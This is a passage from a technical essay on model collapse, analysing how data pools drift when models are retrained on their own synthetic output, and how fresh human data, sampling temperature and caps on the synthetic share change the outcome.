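If the pool grows without limit, the steps have an infinite sum, however small a schedule makes each one. This follows from the Abel–Dini theorem, a nineteenth-century result. If a sequence of positive numbers has an infinite sum, and we divide each number by the running total, the new sequence also has an infinite sum. Here the numbers are the batch sizes n_t and the running total is the pool size N_t, which also includes the N_0 real samples, but these don't affect the argument.

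If the pool grows without end, then from any generation k it at least doubles by some later generation m. Every pool size in between is at most N_m, so each step in this stretch is at least n_t/N_m. These steps add up to at least (N_m − N_k)/N_m, which is at least one half. The pool doubles infinitely often, and each doubling adds at least another half, so the sum grows without limit.

By the second part of the theorem, the sum is finite if we divide each term by the running total raised to any power greater than 1. In generation t, a random error adds s² n_t/N_t² to the expected squared error, where N_t is the pool size, while a constant bias b adds b n_t/N_t to the drift. So the total expected squared error from random errors is finite on every schedule, while the total drift from bias is always infinite.

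The same conclusion follows from the original data's share of the pool. Each generation multiplies that share by 1 − g_t, and after T generations it is N_0/N_T, which goes to zero. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* uses the rule that a product of such factors goes to zero exactly when the g_t have an infinite sum (or one of them equals 1). Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, apply this rule to corrections from outside data. In their example, a correction with weight 1/(t+2) in generation t eventually removes the entire initial discrepancy, although the weight goes to zero. With weight 1/(t+2)², half of it is never removed. In a closed pool, steps as small as 1/(t+2)² are possible only if the pool's size levels off at twice the original.

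The sum of the steps measures how far the drift has progressed. It cannot exceed ln(N/N_0), the natural logarithm of how many times larger the pool has become, and it approaches that value when the batches are small compared with the pool. Growing the pool from 100 samples to 200 therefore adds as much to the sum as growing it from a billion to two billion.

### Drift in the average and in the variance

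In the earlier example, the heights of 100 people have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. If the model's output is always 1 centimetre taller on average than its training data, each generation raises the pool's average by g_t centimetres. The total drift is then 1 centimetre times the clock, or about ln(N/N_0) centimetres.

Suppose instead that the model gets the average right but its output has 10% less variance than its training data. Generation t then multiplies the pool's variance by 1 − 0.1 g_t. If samples arrive one at a time, the variance falls to about (N/N_0)^(−0.1) of its original value, so it halves by the time the pool is 2^10, or 1,024, times its initial size.

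| How the pool of 100 grows 1,024-fold | Generations | Drift of the average (bias of 1 cm) | Variance left (output has 10% too little) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample at a time | 102,300 | 6.9 cm | 0.50 |
| Equal batches of 100 | 1,023 | 6.5 cm | 0.52 |
| The pool doubles each generation | 10 | 5.0 cm | 0.60 |
| One batch | 1 | 1.0 cm | 0.90 |

On any schedule that continues forever, the average drifts without limit and the variance goes to zero. In the same example, the typical miss from random error is at most 1.4 centimetres.

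For a given pool size, large batches cause less drift because the model's error passes through fewer rounds of training. For a given number of generations, they cause more. After 20 generations the drift is 2.6 centimetres with equal batches and 10 centimetres if the pool doubles each generation, but the first pool holds 2,100 samples and the second more than 100 million. The drift after G generations is at most G times the bias, which is the drift when each new batch replaces the old data. Ten generations of replacement would move the average by 10 centimetres and leave 35% of the variance.

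The size of the error matters far more than the schedule. If the output has 10% too little variance, the pool's variance falls as (N/N_0)^(−0.1) and halves when the pool reaches 1,024 times its original size. With a 5% shortfall, the pool must grow about a million times to halve the variance, and with a 1% shortfall about 10^30 times, a size no pool will ever reach. Under replacement, a 1% shortfall halves the variance in 69 generations. The theorem covers any constant error, however small, but accumulation makes the smallest ones harmless in practice.

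More real data reduces random error but has no effect on a constant bias. With 100 real heights and a bias of 1 millimetre, the pool would have to grow a millionfold before the drift caused by the bias matched the random error. With 10,000 real heights, the random error is ten times smaller, and the drift overtakes it when the pool has grown about fourfold. For the same growth factor, the drift in millimetres is the same in both cases, but it is easier to see with the larger dataset because there is less random error.

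*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* proves a power law of the same kind for accumulating data when the error comes from keeping only the generated samples closest to a chosen target. For Gaussian data and batches of equal size, the variance goes to zero with probability 1, at least as fast as some negative power of the number of generations. In simulations with 200 samples per generation, the variance fell quickly at first and then more and more slowly, as the logarithmic clock predicts.

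### Where the pool comes to rest

In the examples so far, the error never stops moving the pool. More generally, a pool can settle only at a distribution Q that the model reproduces exactly, so that T(Q) = Q. Whether models end up away from the real distribution therefore depends on which distributions satisfy this equation.

Suppose a developer uses regularisation, a common technique that pulls a model's estimates towards a default value to prevent overfitting. Say the real average height is 175 centimetres, the default is 165, and the model's output always averages one tenth of the way from the pool's average to the default. If samples are added one at a time, the pool's average falls to about 170 by the time the pool is 1,024 times its original size, and it approaches 165 as the pool keeps growing. If the real average were 160, the pool's average would also approach 165. The drift has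 a limit in both cases, but the limit doesn't depend on the population's real average.

The real distribution could be the resting place only by chance or by design. Without curation, it can affect the loop only through the first N_0 samples. If two different populations produced the same N_0 samples, their loops would behave identically, and at most one could end at its own real distribution. When T has a single resting place that attracts every pool, even those first samples do not affect the outcome.

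*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) shows the same dependence on the source in a loop that adds both newly collected and synthetic data in every round. If the collection has a fixed bias, the models converge to the biased distribution as fast as they would converge to the real one with unbiased new data.

One can state the argument as a theorem about any feature that has an average, such as height or the share of sentences that contain a rare word. Choose a level L, and assume two things:

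- Whenever the pool's average is above L, the model's output averages at least some fixed amount δ less than the pool.
- Whenever the pool's average is at or below L, the output's average is also at or below L.

Then the pool's average ends at or below L on any schedule that grows the pool without limit. While the average is above L, generation t lowers it by at least δ g_t, apart from noise. The g_t sum to infinity, so the average cannot stay above L forever. Noise can't prevent this if the feature's variance never exceeds s², because the total variance of the noise is then below s²/N_0, the same bound as for random error. If the real average is above L, the pool's average ends up below it by at least the difference between the real average and L.

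The second assumption excludes models that overcorrect. Suppose the target is zero and the model's output always averages minus twice the pool's average. Small batches would bring the pool's average steadily to zero, but if each batch more than triples the pool's size, the average switches sign each time and moves further from zero. For such a model, the schedule determines whether the average approaches the target as well as how fast it moves.

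An error can also have a direction without getting worse over time. Suppose the real data are heights with two humps, one for women and one for men, and the model can only fit a single bell curve. Its output has the pool's mean and variance but no humps. Adding this output leaves the pool's mean and variance unchanged, so the next model fits the same bell curve, apart from random error. The humps fade from the pool as the share of real data, N_0/N, shrinks, but no later model is worse than the first. Limited capacity, which Shumailov and colleagues list as a source of collapse, therefore causes unlimited drift only if the model also distorts its own output when it trains on it.

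### Sampling temperature

Language models have a setting, called temperature, that produces this kind of repeated distortion. It controls how a model draws the next token from its probabilities. At temperature 1, the model uses the probabilities as they are. At any other temperature, it raises each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Temperatures below 1 make likely tokens more likely and rare ones rarer, and developers often use them to make text more reliable. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even.

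Suppose the real data contain two tokens, 60% A and 40% B, and the model learns these shares perfectly but generates at a temperature of 0.8. Its output is then 62.4% A. If samples are added to the pool one at a time, and we ignore random variation in sampling, the share of A in the pool reaches about 88% when the pool is 1,024 times its original size and 99% at about 100,000 times. At a temperature of 1.25, the share of A instead falls to about 52.5% at 1,024 times and approaches 50% as the pool keeps growing.

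*Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) studies the general case. The model chooses from a finite list of outputs, such as words, sentences or categories of sentences. Data accumulate one sample at a time on top of a fixed real dataset, so a pool of k samples moves by a step of 1/(k+1) towards the temperature-adjusted distribution. The theorems assume that the trained model always stays within some small fixed distance of the pool's proportions.

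At temperature 1, the pool drifts only a finite amount if the training errors average to zero, and a larger initial dataset makes the drift smaller. This agrees with the result for random error. At temperatures above 1, the probabilities converge, with probability 1, to a state in which some outputs may have a probability of zero and the rest are equally likely. A larger pool makes it more likely that no output gets trapped near zero. At temperatures below 1, a few outputs end up with nearly all the probability. If the model learns perfectly, a single output approaches probability 1 from almost every starting point. Marchi and colleagues conclude that at any temperature other than 1, the pool eventually loses the information in the original data unless someone preserves those data and puts them back in.

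The proof approximates the loop by a differential equation that moves the distribution continuously from Q towards T(Q). This is a standard method for random processes with shrinking steps, and in its usual form it requires the steps to have an infinite sum and their squares a finite sum. Adding one sample at a time meets both conditions. A footnote extends the results to batches of varying size, provided the size stays below a fixed limit. The theorems therefore do not cover a pool that doubles in every generation, where each step is one half and the squares also have an infinite sum.

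For temperatures below 1, and without sampling noise, a direct argument covers the remaining schedules. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 increases the share of the most common output, unless that share is already 100% or all outputs are tied. The new pool is an average of the old pool and the model's output, so the leading share grows in every generation, whatever the batch size. It cannot settle below 100%, because the leading output's share in the model's output would stay above its share in the pool by some minimum amount, and the steps have an infinite sum. Sampling noise can change which output gets ahead early, especially in a small pool.

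The speed again depends on the size of the distortion. At a temperature of 0.99, the pool would have to grow by a factor of about 10^30 for the share of A in the example to rise from 60% to 69%. Marchi and colleagues' phrase "no matter how small the biasing", in their conclusion, is correct about the eventual outcome but does not indicate when it arrives.

At a temperature of zero, the model generates only its most likely output, and every other output survives only in the original data, whose share is N_0/N. Gerstgrasser and colleagues sampled with some randomness in all their experiments and left deterministic generation to future work. They also distinguished unbounded test error from several related phenomena, including collapse to one or a few kinds of output and collapse to uniformity, which Marchi and colleagues derive from temperatures below and above 1, respectively.

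### Other errors that keep their direction

A sampler can produce a systematic error even when the model itself has none. Programs generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. *Break Step* (2026) describes seven models that quickly lost their diversity when every request in every generation used the same seed. That seed's sequence happened to favour certain phrases, and because the sequence never changed, the bias did not average out. All seven models kept their diversity when each request had its own independent seed.

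The phrases were already in the random draws before any training, but after three generations the models had learned them. When the researchers switched to independent seeds for sampling, nearly half of the text from one sequence of models still opened with the phrase that had opened all of it under the shared seed. The effect grew with the share of requests that used the repeated seed. Repeating the same randomness turned a random error into a systematic one.

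Models may also lose variety without any unusual sampling. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Fan Wu and colleagues that a model's output is already less diverse than its training data, an effect they call generative monoculture. For images, *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) reports that generators often trade diversity for fidelity. Each picture looks more realistic, but together the pictures cover only a limited part of the variety in real images. One measure of this coverage is the fraction of real images that closely resemble at least one generated image.

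These findings support the assumption that models produce too little variety, but they concern a single round. The power-law loss in the example occurs only if a model trained on a narrower pool narrows it again by a similar proportion. Sampling at low temperature does this because it applies the same distortion to whatever the model has learned. A model that simply has trouble with unusual images may not, since a pool with fewer of them may be easier to reproduce.

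Adding data does not help once the error has changed what the data contain. Zhang and Chen (2026) show this in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* for variable screening, in which a statistician narrows a long list of possible predictors to the most promising ones before fitting a model. One of their datasets has 71 observations and 4,088 gene-expression measurements. When each model supplies the labels for the next round, the screening ranks genes by how well they predict the previous model's labels, which may no longer match the real ones. If it discards a relevant gene, no later model that uses the selected list can include that gene.

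A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the ranking, but it cannot correct a ranking that the labels have reversed. Zhang and Chen find that accumulation can avoid the problem if the relevant variables still rank above the irrelevant ones in the pooled data and the sample is large enough to tell them apart. The first condition limits how far the pool can have drifted, and accumulation does not guarantee that it holds.

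### When the drift stops or stays bounded

The argument assumes that synthetic data keep arriving indefinitely, that the error does not fade as the pool grows, and that the learner is imperfect.

The clock stops when developers stop adding synthetic data. If a model's output has 10% too little variance, a pool that grows tenfold and then stays the same size keeps between 79% and 91% of its variance, depending on how the synthetic data are divided into batches. This is more reassuring when the real dataset is large. At the 100 billion words a day that Altman reported in February 2024, OpenAI alone would need about twenty years to match the quadrillion tokens of public text, and that would move the clock by at most 0.69. (The daily rate has risen since then.) A hospital with 1,000 patient records could generate a million synthetic ones in far less time and move the clock by up to 6.9.

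An error that shrinks as the pool grows can keep its direction for ever and still cause only limited drift. Suppose a model trained on N samples has a bias of c/√N. Generation t then moves the average by g_t × c/√N_(t−1), which is at most

2c × (1/√N_(t−1) − 1/√N_t).

When we add these up over all generations, the middle terms cancel and the total stays below 2c/√N_0, or twice the first model's bias, for every schedule. Under replacement, Xu and colleagues found that the same bias causes collapse unless the batches grow faster than t². More generally, if the bias shrinks as N^(−q) with q between 0 and 1, the total drift under accumulation is at most 1/q times the first model's bias. With q equal to 0.1, the drift could therefore be up to ten times that bias.

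The Gaussian model that slightly underestimates its own variance also belongs to this group, because its total expected loss of variance is small on every schedule.

If the error shrinks more slowly than any power of N, whether the drift stays bounded can depend on how fast the pool grows. With a bias proportional to 1/ln N, the drift grows without limit when the batches are equal or when the pool doubles each generation. It stays bounded if the pool's size is squared each generation, from 100 to 10,000 to 100 million, but growth this fast could not continue for more than a few generations.

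Whether an error shrinks as the pool grows depends on its cause. Barzilai and Shamir's guarantee for maximum likelihood assumes that some setting of the parameters gives the real distribution exactly, and in smooth models of this kind the bias usually falls in proportion to 1/N. By contrast, a temperature setting distorts the output by the same rule at every pool size. Errors from the training procedure can also persist with unlimited data, according to Shumailov and colleagues. The outcome then depends on whether those errors repeat when a model trains on its own output. Developers use larger models as their datasets grow, which may reduce some of these errors, but a larger model trained on a distorted pool will also reproduce the distortion more faithfully.

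A model that learns its training distribution perfectly does not drift. Zenil and colleagues derive this from the loss that developers use to train language models. If a new model R trains on unlimited data from a distribution Q, its expected loss is the entropy of Q plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from R to Q. Training cannot change the entropy, and the divergence is zero only when R equals Q, so the best possible successor is an exact copy. They therefore call pure self-imitation an "identity operation". With finite samples, the copy has random error, which stays bounded when data accumulate.

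Marchi and colleagues compare the loop at temperature 1 to a marginally stable system, which neither returns to its starting point after a disturbance nor keeps moving away from it. A ball on a flat table, for example, stays wherever it is put, but a slight tilt makes it roll. They add that the conditions for this case are hard to verify. The training errors must average to zero, and if several models share a pool, all of them must use temperature 1, which Marchi and colleagues consider especially unlikely for data on the public web.

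## The premise that no new real data arrive

In a closed loop, where no new real data arrive, a perfect learner stays at the distribution it learned from its first sample. If real samples keep arriving fast enough, it converges to the real distribution, even if nobody can tell those samples from the generated ones and even if their share of the pool shrinks to zero. For such a learner, the claim therefore depends entirely on the premise that no new real data arrive.

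### How much new real data is enough

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (July 2026), Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems works out the exact condition. Suppose generation t adds r_t new real samples as well as n_t synthetic ones, and let N_t count everything in the pool. The learner copies the pool's proportions exactly, so its synthetic samples have the same distribution as the pool they join. If P* is the real distribution and P_t is the model's distribution after generation t, the new pool is a weighted average:

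N_t × P_t = (N_(t−1) + n_t) × P_(t−1) + r_t × P*.

Subtracting N_t × P* from both sides and dividing by N_t gives

P_t − P* = (1 − r_t/N_t) × (P_(t−1) − P*).

Each generation therefore multiplies the model's error by 1 − r_t/N_t, where r_t/N_t is the newest real samples' share of the whole pool. In the coin example, ten real tosses of a fair coin gave six heads, so the model's error is 10 percentage points. Adding ten synthetic tosses with six heads and ten new real tosses with five brings the pool to 17 heads in 30 tosses. The new real tosses are a third of the pool, so the error falls by a third, to 6.7 points.

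The synthetic samples enter the formula only through N_t. They make the pool larger, so each new real sample moves this learner less, but they do not push it away from the truth.

After T generations, the fraction of the initial error that remains is

(1 − r_1/N_1) × (1 − r_2/N_2) × … × (1 − r_T/N_T).

This product goes to zero if and only if the sum r_1/N_1 + r_2/N_2 + … is infinite. Since 1 − x is at most e^(−x), the product is at most e raised to minus the sum, so it goes to zero when the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, its terms eventually become small enough that each factor 1 − x is at least e^(−2x). The rest of the product then stays above some positive number, and part of the initial error is permanent.

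Suppose the pool starts with 1,000 real samples, and each generation adds a fixed number of real samples and a fixed number of synthetic ones. The terms r_t/N_t then shrink in proportion to 1/t, but their sum is infinite, so the model converges. Hardt shows that the error falls as t^(−a), where a is the real share of each addition, which can be extremely slow. The table assumes that each generation adds 1,000 samples in total.

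| Real share of each addition | Generations until the initial error halves | Generations until a tenth of it is left |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 9 |
| 50% | 4 | about 130 |
| 25% | about 21 | about 14,000 |
| 10% | about 1,500 | about 15 billion |
| 1% | about 10^30 | about 10^100 |

If real additions stay at 100 per generation but the synthetic batches grow in proportion to t (100, then 200, then 300 and so on), the pool grows roughly as t² and the sum is finite. As a result, 58% of the initial error remains forever, even though real data never stop arriving. By generation 1,000 the pool contains 101,000 real samples, and a perfect learner trained on those alone would remove about 99% of the initial error.

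If no new real data arrive, every r_t is zero and every factor equals 1. The initial error then stays unchanged whatever the schedule of synthetic data, which is the claim in its weakest sense.

The model can still converge to the real distribution when the real share of the pool goes to zero. If real additions stay at 100 while the synthetic batches grow as 100 ln t, the real share of both the additions and the pool goes to zero. The model still converges because the terms r_t/N_t are close to 1/(t ln t), which has an infinite sum. However, the error falls roughly as 1/ln t, which is too slow to be of much practical use. A synthetic share that approaches 100% therefore does not determine whether the model reaches the real distribution.

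Hardt also considers a loop that discards old data. If each model trains on 10% fresh real data and 90% samples from its predecessor, the error falls by 10% every generation and halves in seven. If data accumulate with the same real share, halving the error takes about 1,500 generations, because the old synthetic data still contain the errors of earlier models. This comparison assumes that every batch is large enough to have no sampling noise.

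### Adding random error

*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) reintroduces the noise. The real distribution is a Gaussian in any number of dimensions, and the model estimates its mean and covariance (the spread in each direction and how the directions vary together). The pool starts with at least one real sample. Every later sample comes from the real distribution with some probability and otherwise from the current model. The next model is fitted to the whole pool, with no labels marking which samples are real.

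They prove that the same condition decides the outcome, whatever the batch sizes. It depends on a sum over all generations, in which each term is a batch's expected real share multiplied by the fraction of the pool that the batch makes up. The mean, the covariance and the whole fitted distribution all converge to the truth if this sum is infinite, and none of them does if it is finite. Any fixed positive share of real data in the additions is enough on every schedule, because the batches' fractions of a pool that grows without limit always have an infinite sum, as in the argument about drift.

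With equal batches, the error keeps falling if the real share shrinks as 1/ln t or 1/ln ln t, but it levels off if the share shrinks as 1/√t or 1/t. Turgeman and Tirer found this pattern when they simulated all four cases for 100,000 generations. With no new real data, the expected squared error of the mean stays between one and two times its starting value. The cancelling sum gives the same bound for an average.

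They also find that the error falls more slowly once more than half of each batch is synthetic. The squared error from early generations shrinks as N^(−2a), where a is the real share of new samples, and the squared error from noise in newer samples shrinks as 1/N. The slower of the two determines the overall rate, and they are equal when a is one half. If most new samples are real, synthetic data multiply the error by a constant but do not change the rate at which it falls. If most are synthetic, the rate drops, and halving the squared error takes a pool 32 times as large when 90% of new samples are synthetic and 10^15 times as large when 99% are.

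The error can also rise before it falls. In an example that starts with 20 real samples and adds batches of 10, the squared error first rises by 25% if the batches are 90% synthetic and by 62% if they are 99% synthetic. A developer who stopped after a few generations would see only the rise.

Turgeman and Tirer use the same setting to measure how much identifying the real samples would improve the estimate. When 90% of the added samples are synthetic and the pool reaches a million samples, about 100,000 of them are real, but the estimate from the mixed pool is only about as accurate as one from a hundred real samples. The convergence theorem is therefore consistent with very inefficient use of the real data.

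*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* drops the Gaussian. Kevin Wang, Hongqian Niu and Didong Li call their set-up contaminated recursive training. In every round, a fixed number of new real samples and a fixed number of samples from the latest model join an accumulating pool, and the learner trains on all of it. They make two assumptions:

- Given n samples from any distribution in a suitable class, the learner's output lies within a constant times n^(−p) of that distribution. The class must contain every mixture of its members, because the pool is itself a mixture.
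- The distance between distributions is convex, which means that the distance to a mixture is never more than the weighted average of the distances to its parts.

The distance from the real distribution then shrinks at least as fast as the slower of t^(−a) and t^(−p), with an extra logarithmic factor if a and p are equal. For an ordinary average, p is one half, which agrees with Turgeman and Tirer's turning point. Wang, Niu and Li also cover real data whose collection is biased at first. If the bias fades as t^(−q), the smallest of a, p and q determines the rate.

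The first assumption is the demanding one, because it requires the learner's error to approach zero as the pool grows, whatever mixture of data the pool contains. Wang, Niu and Li cite such results for several classes of neural network whose architectures meet certain conditions. But they acknowledge that many common training objectives, including the cross-entropy loss of language models, do not directly satisfy the assumptions.

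### What one round of retraining can gain

The results so far describe the long run, but in *From Collapse to Improvement* (February 2026), Soham Bakshi and Sunrit Chakraborty study what a single round can achieve. They prove that if the new data depend on the real distribution only through the old data, then for any estimate based on the new data, some estimate based on the old data alone is at least as good on average.

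An estimate that uses synthetic data depends on which samples the model happened to generate, and the proof averages out this randomness. Someone who has the original data and knows how the model generates samples could compute the estimate for every possible batch and take the average. For a convex loss, such as squared error, the averaged estimate has an expected loss no higher than that of the estimate from a single batch. In the height example, the average over all possible synthetic batches is the average height of the 100 real people. The result also holds when synthetic data accumulate.

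The theorem applies only if the distribution of the new data is known, since the average cannot be computed without it. Like the general limit on information, the theorem concerns the best available method, so a method that used the original data poorly could still gain from the new data.

Bakshi and Chakraborty add a partial converse. Suppose the next training set mixes the old model's output with any positive share of real data, and is so large that sampling noise disappears. A new model fitted by maximum likelihood then predicts real data at least as well as the old one did. The new model fits the mixture at least as well as the old model does, because it was fitted to maximize likelihood on that mixture. It cannot fit the old model's output better than the old model itself, so it must do at least as well on the real part. If the family of models is convex and the old model is close enough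 to the best one, the new model predicts real data strictly better.

Without the large sample, a steady supply of real data can still leave a loop worse off. Bakshi and Chakraborty give a formula for loops that discard old data and train each time on n samples, a fraction a of them real. The expected squared error settles at

1 / (1 − (1 − 1/n)(1 − a)²)

times the error of a model trained on n real samples. With 1,000 samples per round and 10% real data, this is about 5.2. Under accumulation, the error for the same real share eventually goes to zero, so the quick correction that Hardt found for the loop without old data has a price: the noise never averages out. The price disappears if the batches grow. Bakshi and Chakraborty prove that a discarding loop converges even when its real share falls as 1/t, provided the batches grow as t². In their simulations, accumulation failed to converge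 with that same schedule. The criterion predicts this, since a batch of size t² makes up only about 3/t of an accumulated pool, and 3/t times 1/t has a finite sum.

Borkar's model also has no accumulation. Each round consists of a fixed number of samples, each drawn from an outside source with probability a and otherwise from the previous round's distribution. The proportions of values among these samples become the next distribution. If a is zero, the loop is closed, and with probability 1 every sample eventually has the same value. If a is positive, however small, the loop is open, and the long-run average of the distributions equals the real one. The distributions still fluctuate around that average, and Borkar calls this loss of quality "degeneration" to distinguish it from collapse.

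In the coin example with replacement, every run ended stuck on all heads or all tails. If each of the ten tosses per round instead has a 10% chance of being real, a round can still come up all heads, but a real toss will eventually land tails. Under Bakshi and Chakraborty's formula, the long-run squared error is about 3.7 times that of ten real tosses, compared with ten times when no new real tosses arrive.

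### Tests with images and text

Wang, Niu and Li trained a diffusion image generator on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in 300 rounds of 300 images. Image quality, measured by FID, improved steadily only when each round included some real images. They then fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text for 50 rounds. With no real text, the variety of its output fell nearly to zero and its perplexity on unseen text rose. With 10% real text per round, variety held up and perplexity kept falling.

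These runs carried the model's parameters from one round to the next and trained only on the newest batch. The all-synthetic run is therefore closer to replacement than to accumulation, and its collapse is not evidence about a closed pool. The runs with 10% real data support the theorem better, but they support only the direction of its prediction because they did not test the predicted rates.

Turgeman and Tirer kept the whole pool in a similar experiment with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. For every share of new real images they tried, FID stayed better than its starting value in every round. With no new real images, FID never improved but stayed bounded. Contrary to the theory, FID stopped improving after some time when most new images were synthetic. They suggest that a better training procedure or a larger model might remove this plateau. A systematic error that persists as the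 pool grows would also produce a plateau.

### Fresh data and a model that errs in one direction

The convergence theorems all assume a learner that would reach the real distribution given enough real data. A model with a constant bias would not, so real data have to keep counteracting that bias.

Take the model whose output is always 1 centimetre taller on average than its training data. Suppose a share a of every addition is real, and the pool's average is already d centimetres too high. The real samples are d centimetres shorter than the pool on average, and the synthetic ones are 1 centimetre taller. The average stops moving when the two effects balance:

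a × d = (1 − a) × 1, so d = (1 − a)/a.

If half of the additions are real, the pool settles 1 centimetre too high, and if only 10% are real, it settles 9 centimetres too high. The pool with 10% real additions approaches that level slowly. By the time it has grown 1,024-fold, one sample at a time, it has drifted about 4.5 centimetres, compared with 6.9 centimetres if no new real data arrive.

The sampling-temperature example (60% A in the real data, a temperature of 0.8) behaves the same way. A's share settles at about 92% with 10% real additions and at about 63% with 50%, instead of going to 100%.

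A steady supply of fresh real data therefore limits the drift, but the limit can be far from the truth. The share of real data also matters more than it does for a perfect learner. If the share falls as 1/ln t, a perfect learner converges, but the biased height model's drift grows without limit because its resting point, (1 − a)/a, keeps growing. For a model with a constant error, the claim therefore holds even if new real data keep arriving, as long as their share of new data goes to zero.

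### Whether human text keeps arriving

The premise is false for the web as a whole because people are still writing. The smaller the share of new content that comes from people, the closer the premise is to being true.

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study from August 2026, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues ran an AI detector on 10,000 English pages from each of 49 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship or editing. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the figure was 35%. The 35% figure is more relevant here because it describes new pages rather than the accumulated stock.

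The estimate has weaknesses. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, according to the Pew Research Center's methodology, and these are not a random subset. Sites behind paywalls or logins are probably underrepresented. But the estimate agrees with the finding of Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. They used the Internet Archive and a different method, and found AI-generated or AI-assisted text on 35% of newly published websites. Their data end in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*.

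The share of AI text among all web pages is catching up with its share among newly published ones. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages and estimated that 24% contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. That share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since the start of 2025. Pew estimated 10% using the same detector, and much of the difference probably comes from Visokay and colleagues' correction for AI text that detectors miss. They also cite work by the firm Graphite in which the AI share of newly published English articles rose sharply and then stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026.

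In the favourable case, the synthetic share of new text stays level. If that share is about a third, real data make up well over half of additions, and in the Gaussian theory synthetic data then increase the error by only a constant factor. If the volume of generated text instead keeps growing while people write at a constant pace, the web resembles the schedule that left 58% of the error in place. The two possibilities look much the same over a few years, and data from a finite period cannot show that a sum is infinite.

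Page counts are also a rough guide because they ignore page length and put a fully generated page in the same category as one a person wrote and a chatbot polished. Wang, Niu and Li point out that such joint writing fits neither the human nor the generated category. Bakshi and Chakraborty note that people may pick up habits from the model output they read, which would change the real distribution. New human text would then still correct a model towards how people write now, but not towards how they wrote before.

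Forecasts that human text will "run out" are about when training sets will reach the size of the existing stock. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* puts the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The paper behind that figure, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022, since updated), forecasts that training sets will reach that size between 2026 and 2032. After that, developers could not enlarge the real part of a training set faster than people write, but new writing would continue to arrive. Common Crawl alone holds over 300 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), though many of these are fresh copies of old pages.

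Telling human and AI text apart is harder than collecting them. Open Pangram, the detector in the Pew study, flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT as AI text. It agreed with its maker's commercial model on 96% of pages, but most pages are clearly human. On the rest, the two disagreed often enough that Pew advises against treating either as definitive for a single page. Another detector that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only 15% of AI text in languages other than English.

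Bakshi and Chakraborty note that, for a single sample, the rate at which any detector rejects real text plus the rate at which it accepts synthetic text is at least 1 minus the total variation distance between the two distributions. Detection therefore gets harder as models get closer to human writing, although the synthetic text that detectors miss also does less damage. Neither Hardt's criterion nor the Gaussian one requires detection, but the hundred-for-100,000 example shows how much speed a developer gives up without it.

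### Where the premise nearly holds

Some real datasets can no longer grow, or almost can't. Apart from the occasional rediscovered manuscript or inscription, nobody can collect new samples of the Latin that Romans wrote. A finished clinical trial has a fixed number of patients. The amount of text written before November 2022 is also fixed, so a developer who trusts only that text has a fixed N_0, however much people write now.

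In other cases, new real data arrive but are too small a share of the additions to make much difference. Suppose a language has a digital archive of a million words, its speakers publish 10,000 words a year, and software adds another million each year by translating websites. About 1% of each addition is real, as in the last row of the table, and halving the initial error would take about 10^30 years. The outcome is effectively the same as if no new real data arrived. Visokay and colleagues found less AI text outside English, but their figure combines large and small languages, so it gives little information about a language with a few thousand writers.

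New real data can also stop arriving for a single subject within a large language. Hardt's theorem assumes that real and synthetic batches cover all contexts in the same proportions, where a context is the text that comes before the next token. If they don't, the algebra applies to each context separately, with its own count of new real samples. English as a whole could then satisfy the criterion while a subject that people have stopped writing about, such as the repair of an obsolete machine, receives only generated text. For that subject the sum is zero, and the model keeps whatever errors it had when the last human-written page appeared.

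## Why controlling the synthetic share is not enough

If too little new real data arrives, developers could instead cap the synthetic share. Xie and Hu write that a loop mixing real and synthetic data is safe only while the weight of the synthetic data in each round stays below certain bounds. They say these bounds depend on the task, so a developer needs to know more than the share to apply them.

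Capping the synthetic share limits drift, but a developer cannot predict the size of the drift from the share alone. When the real data are fixed, a cap works mainly by stopping the training pool from growing.

### A cap on the share is a cap on size

Let R be the fixed number of real samples. If at most a fraction s of the pool may be synthetic, real samples must make up at least 1 − s of it, so the pool can hold at most R/(1 − s) samples. With a cap of 30%, that is about 1.43R. A hospital with 1,000 patient records could therefore add at most 428 synthetic records. Doubling its pool would require a synthetic share of 50%, and growing it tenfold would require 90%.

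So no cap below 100% allows a developer to keep adding synthetic data indefinitely to a fixed real stock. A developer who obeys the cap must eventually stop adding data, which stops the logarithmic clock and therefore the drift. At a 30% cap, the clock can advance by at most ln 1.43, or about 0.36. A model whose output is always 1 centimetre too tall then shifts the pool by no more than 0.36 centimetres, and a model that generates 10% too little variance leaves the pool with at least 96% of its variance. These are good results, but an instruction to add 428 synthetic records to 1,000 real ones and then stop would achieve the same.

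Developers can get around the limit in two ways, both of which amount to anchoring. They can replace the old synthetic data with new synthetic data each round, which keeps the pool at 1.43 R as the number of rounds grows. Or they can let the pool grow and count each real sample several times in training.

### The share does not measure the deviation

If generated heights are 1 centimetre too tall on average, the average height in a pool that is 30% synthetic is 0.3 centimetres too high. A pool that is 3% synthetic has the same error if the generated heights are 10 centimetres too tall. The error in the pool's average is the synthetic share multiplied by the average error in the generated heights, and a cap limits only the share.

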